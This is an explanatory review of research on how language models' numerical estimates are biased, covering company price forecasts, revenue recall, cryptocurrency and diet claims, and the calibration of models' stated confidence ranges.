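Neither developer publishes its training corpus, so Cao and colleagues used news archives as a stand-in. They counted articles about each company in US and Chinese financial media over the two years to June 2024. The average company had 26.9 articles in Chinese media and 1.7 in US media. For negative articles, the averages were 14.6 and 0.8.

Wang and colleagues give the example of Hubei Wuchangyu, which received a letter from China's securities regulator about improper revenue accounting and misleading annual reports. A search on the Chinese site Baidu found many articles about the violations and penalties. Google News had one generic article, which mentioned neither the letter nor the violations.

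To measure this difference for every company, Cao and colleagues calculated:

negative-news gap = (Chinese negative articles − US negative articles) ÷ (Chinese negative articles + US negative articles)

A company with nine negative articles in Chinese media and one in US media has a negative-news gap of 0.8. The gap is 1 if all the negative articles appeared in Chinese media, and 0 if both countries' media published the same number or none. The positive-news gap works the same way. The researchers then estimated how the difference between the two models' price forecasts changed with each gap.

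| Kind of news | ChatGPT minus DeepSeek when the gap is 0 | ChatGPT minus DeepSeek when only Chinese media carried it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | +0.3 RMB | +3.0 RMB |
| Positive | +4.4 RMB | −0.7 RMB |

ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek about companies whose bad news had appeared only in China, and slightly more pessimistic about those whose good news had appeared only there. The +0.3 is too small to distinguish from zero.

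The +4.4 needs careful interpretation, because a positive-news gap of zero rarely means balanced coverage. At least 40% of the companies have such a gap, and US media published so little about them that most probably had no good news in either country. For those companies, ChatGPT could only be missing bad news. Cao and colleagues report that their results hold when they exclude companies without any articles.

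Scarce coverage, like heavy promotion, can therefore inflate a forecast. The few US articles were almost evenly balanced, averaging 0.89 positive and 0.79 negative per company, so there was little favourable publicity to push ChatGPT's forecasts up. The absence of bad news was apparently enough to raise them, as the missing-information account predicts. Under the volume account, forecasts should be higher where there is more text, but ChatGPT's were too high for companies that US media hardly covered.

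The result also suggests that a language model could give an inflated estimate for an obscure coin even if the coin's sellers had written almost nothing. The averaging learner described earlier started with a realistic estimate of 7%, so when there was little text, the sellers' figures barely moved it. But a real model's starting estimate may already be too high if its training text lacks reports of failure. Nobody has tested this on coins, and the forecasts for Chinese companies support it only by analogy.

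### Checking the explanation

Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison under different conditions to test whether missing information was the cause. The table gives the difference in price forecasts for each one.

| Condition | ChatGPT minus DeepSeek | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | +2.42 RMB | Yes |
| Chinese companies also listed in the US | +1.68 RMB | Smaller than for other companies |
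| Prompt in Mandarin | +1.52 RMB | Yes |
| Newer, smaller reasoning model (GPT-5 nano) in place of ChatGPT 4.1 | +1.66 RMB | Yes |
| Forecast for 12 months ahead | +1.85 RMB | Yes |
| Web search allowed | +0.53 RMB | Yes |
| Chinese news in the prompt | −0.80 RMB | No |
| 100 invented companies | −0.23 RMB | No |
| 5,844 US companies | −0.15 US dollars | No |

Chinese companies that are also listed in the United States publish more in English and get more attention from US media. Their price difference was 31% smaller than other Chinese companies', and their earnings difference was 55% smaller.

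In the most direct test, the prompt included summaries of all available Chinese news about a company. ChatGPT's average price forecast then fell by 3.2 RMB, from about 14% above the mean actual price to about 3% below it. Its forecasts for individual companies may still have been far too high or too low.

DeepSeek's average forecast changed by only 0.002 RMB, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the model already had the information. This small change is surprising because even repeating the original questions a week later produced reported correlations above 0.95 rather than identical answers. Two years of news should normally move the average a little more than that.

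The researchers also argue that the Chinese news was missing from ChatGPT's training text. By their reasoning, if ChatGPT had learned the news only weakly, its old estimates would still have influenced its answers despite the news in the prompt, and some of the difference would have remained. This argument is less convincing than the rest, since a long set of articles in the prompt could also outweigh something learned weakly in training.

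The researchers created the invented companies by giving 100 real ones made-up Chinese names. Neither model could have any information about these names, and the two models' forecasts were about equal. The test is precise enough to rule out a difference as large as 2.4 RMB, so ChatGPT does not simply raise its forecast for every Chinese company name. Zhang asks why models can produce meaningful forecasts for companies that do not exist, and whether this means that forecasts hardly depend on information about the company. One possible answer is that both models fall back on a typical Chinese share price when they have no information about a company, and that their forecasts diverge only when at least one of them has learned something about it.

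The two models made similar forecasts for US companies. DeepSeek's training text probably includes plenty of English-language business news, so it would not have a matching gap in its coverage of US companies.

### What the discussant questioned

Zhang finds the evidence convincing overall but proposes another possible cause. ChatGPT has fewer Chinese users than DeepSeek, so OpenAI may receive less feedback on its answers about Chinese companies. The difference would then come from post-training rather than the training corpus. The invented companies do not rule out this explanation, because users could have corrected a model only about real companies. The explanation fits less well with the reversal for positive news, unless the feedback happened to follow the same pattern as the news.

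Zhang also points out that the news gap could arise because Chinese and US media cover different companies, report different facts about the same company, or interpret the same facts differently. Only the first two involve missing information. In the third case, ChatGPT has learned from text with a different slant. The sentiment scores used to measure the news gap cannot distinguish between these cases.

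The study also has only one forecast date and one main pair of models, and Zhang asks for more of both. The single date matters most for the claim that ChatGPT was less accurate. Most share prices move with the market, so forecasts for 4,978 companies on one day provide much less evidence than 4,978 independent forecasts would. If the market had risen by 30%, ChatGPT's higher forecasts might have been more accurate. The difference between the two models' forecasts does not depend on what the market did, so it is the firmer result.

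Cao and colleagues warn that the direction may differ for other models and countries, since outsiders cannot see what is missing from a model's training data. They also found that after ChatGPT's release, US-based analysts' forecasts of Chinese companies' earnings became slightly more optimistic relative to those of analysts in China, by 0.4% of the share price. The increase was largest where bad news had appeared mainly in Chinese media. The researchers do not know which analysts used ChatGPT, so they call this evidence only suggestive.

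### Do models make more mistakes about famous companies?

Recalling past revenue is a simpler test than forecasting because it depends only on what a model remembers. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models 197,011 questions, each about one company's revenue in one year. The questions covered 17,621 companies listed in the United States between 1980 and 2022. Four models answered all of them, and three costlier models answered a sample of 8,600. The researchers counted a figure as right if it was within 10% of the true revenue and wrong otherwise, and put replies that gave no figure in a third group.

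Models were more accurate for recent years and larger companies. Llama-3-70B gave the right revenue for 54.17% of companies in 2017 but only 6.32% in 1995. Its odds of a right answer were about 2.7 times as high for a company with ten times the market value (the total price of its shares). Across the four main models, this factor ranged from 2.5 to 3.6.

The odds of a wrong figure also rose with company size, by a factor of 1.2 for Llama-3-70B and 1.1 to 1.8 across the four models. Shah and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to hallucinate about larger companies, and suggest that greater confidence may be the reason.

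Models can respond with a right figure, a wrong figure or no figure, so right and wrong figures can both become more common only if models decline to answer less often. Someone who receives a figure needs to know how often the figures given are wrong. Shah and colleagues do not report that rate, but their results imply that it falls as companies get larger. The first row of the table below is an invented example, and the second applies the factors for Llama-3-70B to it.

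| Company | Right | Wrong | No figure | Wrong, as a share of figures given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 25% | 35% | 40% | 58% |
| Ten times as large | 48% | 39% | 13% | 45% |

The model gives more wrong figures for the larger company, but each figure it gives is more likely to be right. Other realistic starting values produce the same pattern because right answers increased faster than wrong ones in all four models.

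Shah and colleagues' method of comparing years can hide such an improvement. Their hallucination rate for a year is the number of wrong figures divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, so it mainly measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer. In the table, this rate would rise from 47% to 76% between the two companies, even though the model's figures became more reliable.

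These results give no reason to think that fame makes a model's revenue figures less accurate. They fit the finding by Kandpal and colleagues that models are more accurate about facts that appear in more training documents. Companies report their revenue in official filings and most articles presumably repeat the same number, so heavy coverage adds a lot of text but little slant.

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that models' forecasts disagreed with markets mainly because the models confidently misremembered past facts rather than forgot them. A model that seldom declines questions about famous companies can therefore base more forecasts on false figures. ChatGPT may have made a similar mistake with Chinese share prices, since it had to supply the starting price itself.

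The scoring also ignores whether each estimate was too high or too low, but this would be easy to calculate from the models' replies. The most useful comparison would be between companies of similar size but different popularity. Shah and colleagues already have a measure of popularity for 2018 to 2020, the number of customers of the trading app Robinhood who held each share. The models gave right answers more often for popular shares, but the researchers analysed popularity separately from size, and popular companies tend to be large. If the models also gave higher revenue estimates for companies popular with amateur investors than for others of the same size, that would be much closer to evidence that promotion affects the estimates.

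### Preferences for large companies

CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, suggests that models could make more confident and often more optimistic forecasts about large companies because those companies get more coverage. But the research it mentions on company size and sector measured which shares models choose, not their numerical estimates.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 427 large US companies in *Your AI, Not Your View*. For each company, they had another model invent equally strong reasons to buy and to sell its shares. Every reason included a forecast of a 5% rise or fall in the price. They then asked each of the six models ten times whether to buy or sell. Since the evidence was balanced, a model that kept making the same choice was presumably relying on what it had learned in training.

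The models' buy-or-sell choices were more one-sided for the largest quarter of companies than for the smallest. On a scale where 0 means an even split and 1 means the same choice every time, DeepSeek-V3 had the widest difference, scoring 0.86 for the largest quarter and 0.67 for the smallest. The difference between size groups was statistically significant in four models but not in GPT-4.1 or Mistral-24B. Lee and colleagues describe this as a preference for large companies. However, ten decisions to buy get the same score as ten decisions to sell, so the results show that models decided more consistently about large companies but not whether they favoured them.

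Technology had the highest score of any sector for DeepSeek-V3, but energy had the highest for Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. The results by sector are therefore not evidence of a general bias towards technology either.

Two other experiments show the direction of the distortion. In *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave four Qwen models pairs of US companies, from a set of about 150, and asked which was the better investment. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each company's ticker symbol and averaged it over all the company's pairings. The correlation between this average and market value was 0.45 to 0.50. Dimino and colleagues call the average "confidence", but it measures how strongly a model prefers a company to its rivals, not how well calibrated the model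 is.

In a smaller experiment, Shah and colleagues had GPT-4o recall the past revenues of 2,751 companies, forecast the next year's, and then recommend buying or selling, or decline for lack of information. The odds of a recommendation to buy were only about 8% higher for a company ten times as large.

A preference for large companies is not necessarily an error. In the Qwen experiment, the models' preferences correlated about as strongly with free cash flow, the money a company has left after its expenses and investments, as with market value. These correlations don't show whether the models were responding to financial strength, fame or both. A model could also recommend a famous company while giving accurate figures for its revenue and profits, so a recommendation alone doesn't show that the model's estimates are distorted. This limits much of the research on cryptocurrency and portfolio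 advice, which records what models recommend more often than what returns they expect.

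## Cryptocurrency and fad diets: recommendations and the few numerical tests

Whether a model recommends a cryptocurrency does not show whether its numerical estimates about that cryptocurrency are accurate, and the same is true of companies. A model can recommend Bitcoin and still give its past return correctly, or advise against it as too risky while greatly overstating that return.

### What models tell investors to buy

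In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,200 requests for investment advice and gave each one to seven models five times, producing 567,000 samples. The requests covered stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies, savings accounts and mixed portfolios.

When asked for cryptocurrencies, most models favoured famous coins. Four of the seven gave Bitcoin the largest share of the money, from 29% to 39%, and all seven named Ether, the second-largest coin, more often than any other coin. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally and close to 1 if a few products get nearly everything. The average for cryptocurrencies was 0.93, the same as for mutual funds and slightly lower than for stocks. The index compares the recommendations with equal shares, so a model that recommended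 coins in proportion to their market value would also get a high score.

In mixed portfolios, all seven models gave cryptocurrency the smallest share. This doesn't show that they expected low returns, because the requests described investors only as risk-averse or risk-neutral. Caution from post-training may also have reduced the share. Gemini 1.5 Flash declined 10,833 requests about cryptocurrencies and 4,388 about stocks, although Llama 3.1 405B declined far more requests about stocks.

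Zhi and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes listed a product but assigned it no money. They suggest that the training text mentions such a product often, but mostly with warnings about risk. If so, frequent mentions would make a model more likely to name a product, while how favorably the text describes it would affect how much money the model assigns. This is a conjecture, because Zhi and colleagues did not examine any training text.

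Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini 270 times how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and appetite for risk. The models put over 93% of the money for shares into US companies, which made up 59% of a global index fund. They put up to 28% into the three shares that investors had traded most in the previous three months, which made up 9% of the fund. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet later showed similar patterns.

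Over the 18 months from July 2023, the risk-adjusted returns of ChatGPT's and Gemini's lopsided portfolios were not clearly different from the fund's, while Copilot's were worse. Winder and colleagues attribute the good results to a boom in technology shares. The portfolios could include cryptocurrencies, but none of the study's five risk measures separates them from other investments.

### Whether models prefer Bitcoin as money

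The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* surveyed 36 models on 28 scenarios about saving, paying, pricing and settling accounts. The researchers repeated each scenario at several randomness settings and collected 9,072 answers. No prompt named a currency. Models chose Bitcoin in 48.3% of answers, stablecoins (digital coins meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar) in 33.2%, and ordinary money in 8.9%. When the scenario was about long-term saving, they chose Bitcoin in 79.1% of answers.

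The institute has a stake in the subject. It works on Bitcoin policy, and its founder was previously director of policy at BTC Inc. The institute's press release, *AI Models Overwhelmingly Prefer Bitcoin and Digital-Native Money Over Traditional Fiat* (2026), uses the results to predict growing demand for Bitcoin payment systems.

That interest does not make the counts wrong, but the institute interprets them in Bitcoin's favor. Its headline figure of over 90% for digital money includes stablecoins pegged to the dollar. Stablecoins and ordinary money together received 42% of the answers, compared with 48% for Bitcoin. The institute also argues that more capable models choose Bitcoin more often, because Bitcoin's share rose from 41.3% in Claude 3 Haiku to 91.3% in Claude Opus 4.5. But the share was 76.6% in the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.3% in GPT-5.2.

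The prompt also described each model as an autonomous economic agent. Software may have trouble opening a bank account, so this role could favour Bitcoin regardless of how a model rates it as an investment. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) tested the effect of such framing. Nine models ranked eight assets, including cash, gold, Bitcoin and housing, for eight purposes.

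| Purpose given in the question | Bitcoin's average rank (1 is best, 8 is worst) |
|---|---|
| Use by an autonomous economic agent | 1.20 |
| Protection in a crisis or under capital controls | 1.51 |
| Investment return | 3.02 |
| Diversifying a portfolio | 3.10 |
| Medium of exchange | 3.57 |
| Reliable money | 5.01 |
| Store of value | 5.38 |
| Reserve asset | 6.11 |

The results differ most on saving. Bitcoin easily won the long-term saving scenarios in the institute's survey, but it ranked in the lower half as a store of value in Wu's test. The two tests used different models, answer formats and agent roles, but Bitcoin still fell from first place to fifth in Wu's own comparison, which kept the models and answer format the same. The institute acknowledged that the framing of its scenarios may have influenced the results, according to Digital Watch's *AI models favour Bitcoin over fiat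 in landmark study*. ForkLog's *AI Models Favour Bitcoin Over Stablecoins and Fiat* reports that the institute's president, David Zell, cautioned that the preferences "reflect patterns in training data, not real forecasts".

Wu also tested how much the name "Bitcoin" mattered. Each asset came with a short profile stating, for example, whether a government backs it and whether its supply is fixed. Giving Bitcoin the profile of a US Treasury bill (short-term government debt) improved its rank by up to two places. An invented asset called "Bitstone" with Bitcoin's profile ranked about the same as Bitcoin. The name therefore added little once the model had a profile. But ordinary questions about Bitcoin's return don't include a profile, so the model must rely on what it has learned about the name.

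In the open model Gemma 3 27B, Wu found a pattern of activity that responds almost only to text about Bitcoin. Strengthening this pattern raised Bitcoin's average share of the model's suggested portfolios from 8.5% to 13.7%, and suppressing it lowered the share to 3.9%. Researchers could use the same method to test whether preferences and numerical beliefs are connected, by asking the model for Bitcoin's return in a past year at each setting. If the portfolio share changed but the stated return did not, the two would be largely separate in that model.

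### Forecasts about cryptocurrency

The largest numerical test uses probabilities rather than prices or returns. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and asked for the probability of "yes" without any search. They scored the answers with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"

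On up to 178 cryptocurrency questions settled from the end of June 2025 onwards, the four Claude models scored 0.164 to 0.176 (lower is better), and the two Qwen models scored 0.192 and 0.203. Every model did better on these questions than on all topics combined, where the Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192.

Cryptocurrency therefore shows no special weakness on this measure, but its questions may have been easier. If most of them were about whether a coin would reach a price far from its current one, a model could score well by nearly always giving "yes" a low probability. The Brier score also doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low. If half of a set of possible price rises happen, a model that always gives them a probability of 70% and a model that always gives 30% both score 0.29, although the first overestimates the chance of a rise and the second underestimates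 it. Researchers could find the direction of the error by taking only the questions where "yes" means a higher price and subtracting the share that came true from the average stated probability.

A much smaller test hints at the direction of the error. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) included 11 cryptocurrency questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 got 4 right. The correct answer was "yes" for only 3 of the 11, so in at least 4 of its 7 mistakes the model predicted "yes" for something that did not happen. This could be optimism about cryptocurrency if "yes" usually meant a higher price. But all the questions closed in October and November 2025, when Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and a single fall could make several forecasts wrong at once.

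Informal trials by journalists gave mixed results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *ChatGPT Predicts Bitcoin Closes 2025 at $86K While Analysts Target $111K* (2025) reports that in mid-December 2025, ChatGPT forecast a year-end Bitcoin price of about $85,000 to $86,000, roughly 4% below the price at the time and far below the $111,000 that analysts expected. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Price Forecasts for Bitcoin, Ethereum, Solana, and XRP in 2025* (2025) reports that later that month, ChatGPT forecast $92,000 for Bitcoin, about 5% above the price at the time, and $195 for the coin Solana, which was trading at about $122 with only days of the year left. An outdated price could explain the Solana forecast as easily as promotion could.

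A model with a search tool can still encounter sellers' text. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) lists the web pages that a search model retrieved for a question about Bitcoin's price in July 2025. Many came from price-prediction sites, and one predicted $220,145. Another page was about ChatGPT's own forecast, so a model's guess can become a source for later answers. Tests of models with live data, such as *CryptoBench* (2025), measure how well models find and use such material rather than the estimates they would give without it.

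A model that consistently overestimates cryptocurrency prices might be optimistic in general, rather than influenced by promotion in its training data. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 of 16 models leaned towards optimism when they had to infer a probability. The choice of model explained 35.3% of the variation in how they leaned, and the subject area only 3.7%. A test therefore needs comparison topics that nobody promotes.

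A numerical test also needs true values to compare the estimates with. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models expected an average return of 6.60% a year from investments chosen on environmental and social grounds, while retail investors expected 5.20%. These are ten-year forecasts, so we can't tell whether the models' estimates are too high or too low until the ten years are over.

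Nobody appears to have checked models' unaided figures for cryptocurrency's past returns, number of owners, electricity use or failure rate against records. Some of these records are uncertain, so comparisons need care. Kohli, Chakravarty and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Energy Consumption and Carbon Footprints of Cryptocurrencies*, cite one index's estimate that Bitcoin was using between 26 and 177 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in July 2021. An answer of 100 would be nearly four times the lowest figure in that range and just over half the highest.

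### What a test of diets has to separate

For diets, Jia and colleagues' word counts and questions concern whether a treatment works, not how large its effect is. A model might correctly answer that a supplement doesn't cause meaningful weight loss and still give "about 3 kg" when asked how much weight people lose on it.

A model may overestimate the effect of a popular diet for reasons unrelated to the diet's popularity. It may be bad at nutrition arithmetic, such as adding up the calories in a meal, or it may overestimate the effect of every treatment. As an invented example, suppose pooled trials show an average weight loss of 4 kg after a year on both a fashionable fasting diet and ordinary calorie counting. If a model estimates 7 kg for fasting and 6 kg for calorie counting, the signed errors are +75% and +50%. Only the difference of 25 percentage points could be an effect of promotion.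 Testing the model separately on the calories in common foods would show whether arithmetic contributes to the shared error.

The true value also depends on which dieters are counted. If 100 people start a diet, 60 finish and lose an average of 6 kg, and 40 give up and lose an average of 1 kg, the average loss is 6 kg among those who finished but 4 kg among everyone who started. A model that answers 6 kg may have learned mainly from success stories, or its answer may cover only those who finished. The prompt should therefore specify the average among everyone who started the diet.

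Published trials may also be too favourable, as Turner and colleagues found for antidepressants. If this is true of supplement trials, checking a model only against published results would miss part of its error.

### A matched test

Researchers could test both topics with the same design. For each topic, they would choose twenty well-documented quantities and match each with one from a topic that nobody promotes heavily. The paired quantities should have the same unit, refer to the same period, and have similar true values, so that a model's tendency to produce certain digits affects both alike. The table gives examples.

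| Promoted quantity | Matched quantity | Source of the true value | More flattering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average one-year return on all coins, including failed ones | Same for shares in very small companies | Price databases that keep delisted assets | Too high |
| Share of coins delisted within five years | Share of very small companies delisted | Exchange and database records | Too low |
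| Share of adults who own cryptocurrency | Share who own government savings bonds | National surveys | Too high |
| Bitcoin's electricity use in a past year | Electricity use of a country of similar size on this measure | One named index and national statistics | Too low |
| Weight lost after a year of fasting | Weight lost after a year of calorie counting | Meta-analyses, which pool several trials | Too high |
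| Share of people who abandon a fasting diet | Share who abandon calorie counting | The same trials | Too low |

A model would answer each question about fifty times, each time in a new conversation without search. The wording should not assume an effect, so a diet question would ask for the average change in weight, if any. The main result would be the difference in average signed error between the promoted quantities and the quantities matched to them, as in the audit of AI salaries.

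A model that has absorbed sellers' claims should overestimate returns but underestimate failures, so these errors would partly cancel out in a simple average. Researchers should therefore reverse the sign of the error wherever a lower figure makes the product look better, and report each quantity separately.

Percentage error is a poor measure when the true value is close to zero. If a supplement takes off 0.2 kg and a model estimates 2 kg, the signed error is +900%, and one such answer could dominate the average. If the true effect is zero, the percentage error is undefined. For small effects and for returns, which can be negative, the researchers should compare errors in kilograms or percentage points and average them separately from the percentage errors.

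A test with twenty pairs would detect only a fairly large bias. If the difference in signed error typically varied by 30 percentage points from pair to pair, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 points either side of the average. The test could detect a gap of 20 points but would probably miss one as small as the 7.5 points that Trabelsi and colleagues found for AI salaries. Detecting a gap that small would take more than 60 pairs. Asking each question more often would not help much, because most of the uncertainty would come from the choice of quantities.

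## Tests of stated confidence on numerical questions

An inflated estimate does less harm if it comes with a range wide enough to contain the true value. A reader told that an AI job pays between $100,000 and $170,000 knows to check the figure, but probably won't check a range of $134,000 to $137,000. Several groups of researchers have asked models for ranges and counted how often those ranges contained the true value. Few of their questions concern promoted topics, so the results mostly show how reliable models' stated uncertainty is in general.

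### Estimates to the nearest power of ten

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from questions in a student science competition. Each question asks for a rough quantity, such as the weight of all the ants on Earth, as a power of ten. The model answers with a range from 10^L to 10^U, where L and U are whole numbers. The researchers used 500 questions for making adjustments and 500 for testing. They mainly tested small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a low-cost version of Grok.

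When Epstein and colleagues asked language models for 99% confidence intervals, only about 65% of the intervals contained the correct answer. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed this share. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% at 90% stated confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

A model could get a perfect hit rate with absurdly wide ranges, so the researchers also used an interval score, in which lower is better:

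interval score = width + (2 ÷ α) × distance between the interval and the true value

Here α is the chance of a miss implied by the stated confidence, such as 0.10 for a 90% interval, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Suppose the true answer is 10^6 and a model gives 10^3 to 10^5. The interval is 2 powers of ten wide and misses by 1, so the score is 2 + 20 = 22 at 90% confidence and 2 + 200 = 202 at 99%. A range from 10^3 to 10^7 scores only 4. On average, a model scores best by giving the range it has grounds for.

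Some of the misses may come from mistakes in the answer key. One of the paper's four sample questions asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10^13, or 10 trillion. But the state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers less than 3 square centimetres, so the answer is roughly 400 trillion. The test would count a model's correct answer of 10^14 to 10^15 as wrong. If the key has many such mistakes, the models are less overconfident than they look. The mistakes would also help explain why hit rates hardly rise with stated confidence, since a model with good grounds for the correct answer has little reason to widen its range.

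### The "perception tunnel"

Epstein and colleagues propose a different explanation. They assume that a model's knowledge implies a full distribution of possible answers, but that each time it answers, it works from one slice of that distribution as if the slice were the whole. If the slice holds a share β of the probability, and the full distribution is itself well calibrated, then:

hit rate = β × stated confidence

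If β were 0.65, the hit rate would be about 59% for 90% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals, which is close to the flat pattern in the results. This fit is only suggestive because the researchers have not measured β separately.

On this theory, the slice moves at random from one answer to the next. A researcher could therefore ask the same question many times and combine some of the lowest lower bounds with some of the highest upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the full range if their assumptions hold, but they report no experiment testing it.

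The FermiEval study tested whether a model's token probabilities contain more uncertainty than its stated ranges. Intervals built from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities included the correct answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three confidence levels, far more often than its stated ranges did. The method suits FermiEval because the answers are short whole numbers, unlike most salaries.

For a promoted topic, recovering the full distribution would help only if it includes the correct figure. In the earlier example, 80% of documents claimed a return of 30% and 20% gave the correct figure of 5%. A model using only part of the distribution might give a narrow range around 30%, while a 90% interval from the full distribution would run from 5% to 30%. But if nobody had written about the failures, the correct figure might not be in the distribution.

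### The conformal repair

Conformal prediction is a way of widening intervals until they hold the truth as often as they should. It needs a set of questions with known answers but no access to the model's internal state. For 90% intervals and 500 such questions, Epstein and colleagues' version works like this:

1. Ask the model for a 90% interval on each question.
2. Record how far the true answer lies outside the interval. If it lies inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
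3. Sort the 500 results from lowest to highest and take the 451st.
4. Extend every new interval by that amount at both ends.

If the 451st result is 2, a range of 10^5 to 10^6 becomes 10^3 to 10^8. The method works because a new question from the same pool is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that its miss is no larger than the 451st.

After the repair, hit rates were close to their targets for every model. The interval score fell by about 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals, so the gain in hits outweighed the extra width.

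However, this repair widens a range without moving its centre. If a model's range for a salary is $130,000 to $140,000 and the true figure is $120,000, extending the range by $10,000 at each end includes the true figure, but anyone who takes the midpoint still gets $135,000. The guarantee also depends on the new questions resembling those used for the repair, so a repair that uses questions about ants and tennis balls offers no assurance about cryptocurrency.

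### Wages, companies and health

The *OpenEstimate* test by Renda and colleagues is closer to the questions people ask about promoted topics, since it includes pay and company funding. Models had to give a whole distribution for each quantity, with instructions to express uncertainty about the average, not the variation between individuals. The two are easy to confuse, but salaries in a job might range from $60,000 to $200,000 even though the average is almost certainly between $110,000 and $120,000.

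The researchers judged accuracy by comparing the centre of each distribution with an estimate from five random records, such as five job postings. They judged the whole distribution with a score that penalizes probability placed far from the true value. If a model gives a single number, this score equals the absolute error. The table gives the results for o4-mini, one of the better models in the test.

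| Source of the quantities | How often the model was closer than five records | Distribution score relative to five records (below 1 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | 37% | 2.42 |
| Company finance | 51% | 1.01 |
| Health survey | 74% | 1.17 |

The model looks worst on wages partly because five postings already give a good idea of average pay. Five companies give a much poorer idea of average funding, because a single huge deal can distort it. The rows therefore can't show which subject the model had learned best.

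A useful spread is wider where the model's error is larger. The spread rose and fell with the error in the health survey, but it was an unreliable guide to the error for wages and company finance. Spreads were generally too narrow for company finance and, if anything, too wide for wages. Changing the temperature, reasoning effort or prompt wording made little difference.

Renda and colleagues also found that the models' estimates tended to be too high. If a model's distributions are right, a quarter of the true values should fall in the lowest quarter of the distribution, but more than a quarter did for every family of models. This happened with health statistics too, so promotion is not needed to explain it.

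### Newer models

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models 400 similar questions and had them give 95% intervals. The intervals contained the correct answer 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but more reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

The models tended to underestimate when Hobor and colleagues asked what percentage of Americans had a given health condition or habit, whereas their errors in *OpenEstimate* were mostly upward. The median answer to Hobor and colleagues' questions was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Both tests drew on the same US health survey but asked about different quantities. Researchers therefore cannot correct language models' estimates simply by subtracting a fixed upward bias.

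Hobor and colleagues conclude that models do well on commonly discussed topics and struggle with specialized health data. This would be the closest result on popularity and numerical accuracy, but the measure is doubtful. They counted how often a model came closer to the true figure than a constant answer of 50%, which is easy to beat when the true figure is very small. Models beat that answer 97.5% of the time on health conditions that affect under 20% of people and 57.8% of the time on those that affect more than half. They beat it 88.9% of the time on personality questions, many of which ask how many people have extreme scores. Few people do, so the high rate may have little to do with familiarity.

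Conformal prediction again brought most hit rates close to the target, but it made the ranges much wider. Hobor and colleagues put the necessary widening at two to five times. Their formula implies four to ten times, because the new range extends two to five original widths on each side of the estimate. A salary range $20,000 wide would become $80,000 to $200,000 wide.

Hit rates were higher when models forecast news events with a search tool. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models a searchable collection of news articles and asked them 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best hit rate. Some questions were easier than real forecasts. One asked how many people had died in a June 2025 air crash, a number the articles probably reported.

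| Test | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | About 65% on average | No |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% | No |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% | Yes |

The three tests used different questions, so search can't explain the whole difference in their results. In Qin and Andriushchenko's own comparison, search helped weaker models most and the strongest ones only slightly. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had higher hit rates than their predecessors, so later models may do better still. The prompt's wording matters too. GPT-5.4's hit rate fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt didn't name a confidence level.

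### How a good average can hide a bad topic

The hit rate for a whole test can match the stated confidence exactly even when the rate for one topic is far off, for example when promoted topics make up a fifth of the questions.

| Questions | Share of the test | Hit rate of 90% intervals | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other topics | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| Promoted topics | 20% | 70% | 14% |
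| All | 100% | | 90% |

The model is slightly underconfident on most topics and far too confident on the promoted ones. These errors cancel out, so overall coverage is already 90%, and a conformal correction fitted to all the questions together would change almost nothing. Correcting the promoted topics separately would work, but it requires true values for each of them.

Calibration within each group is a stricter standard than overall calibration. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbabilityBench* that a forecaster who always states the overall rate is calibrated overall but need not be calibrated in any particular group. They also found that the usual measure of within-group error is above zero even for perfect probabilities, because small groups differ by chance. Fifty questions on promoted topics would be enough to notice a drop from 95% to 70%. Measuring a difference between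 90% and 85% to within 5 points either way would take about 330 questions in each group.

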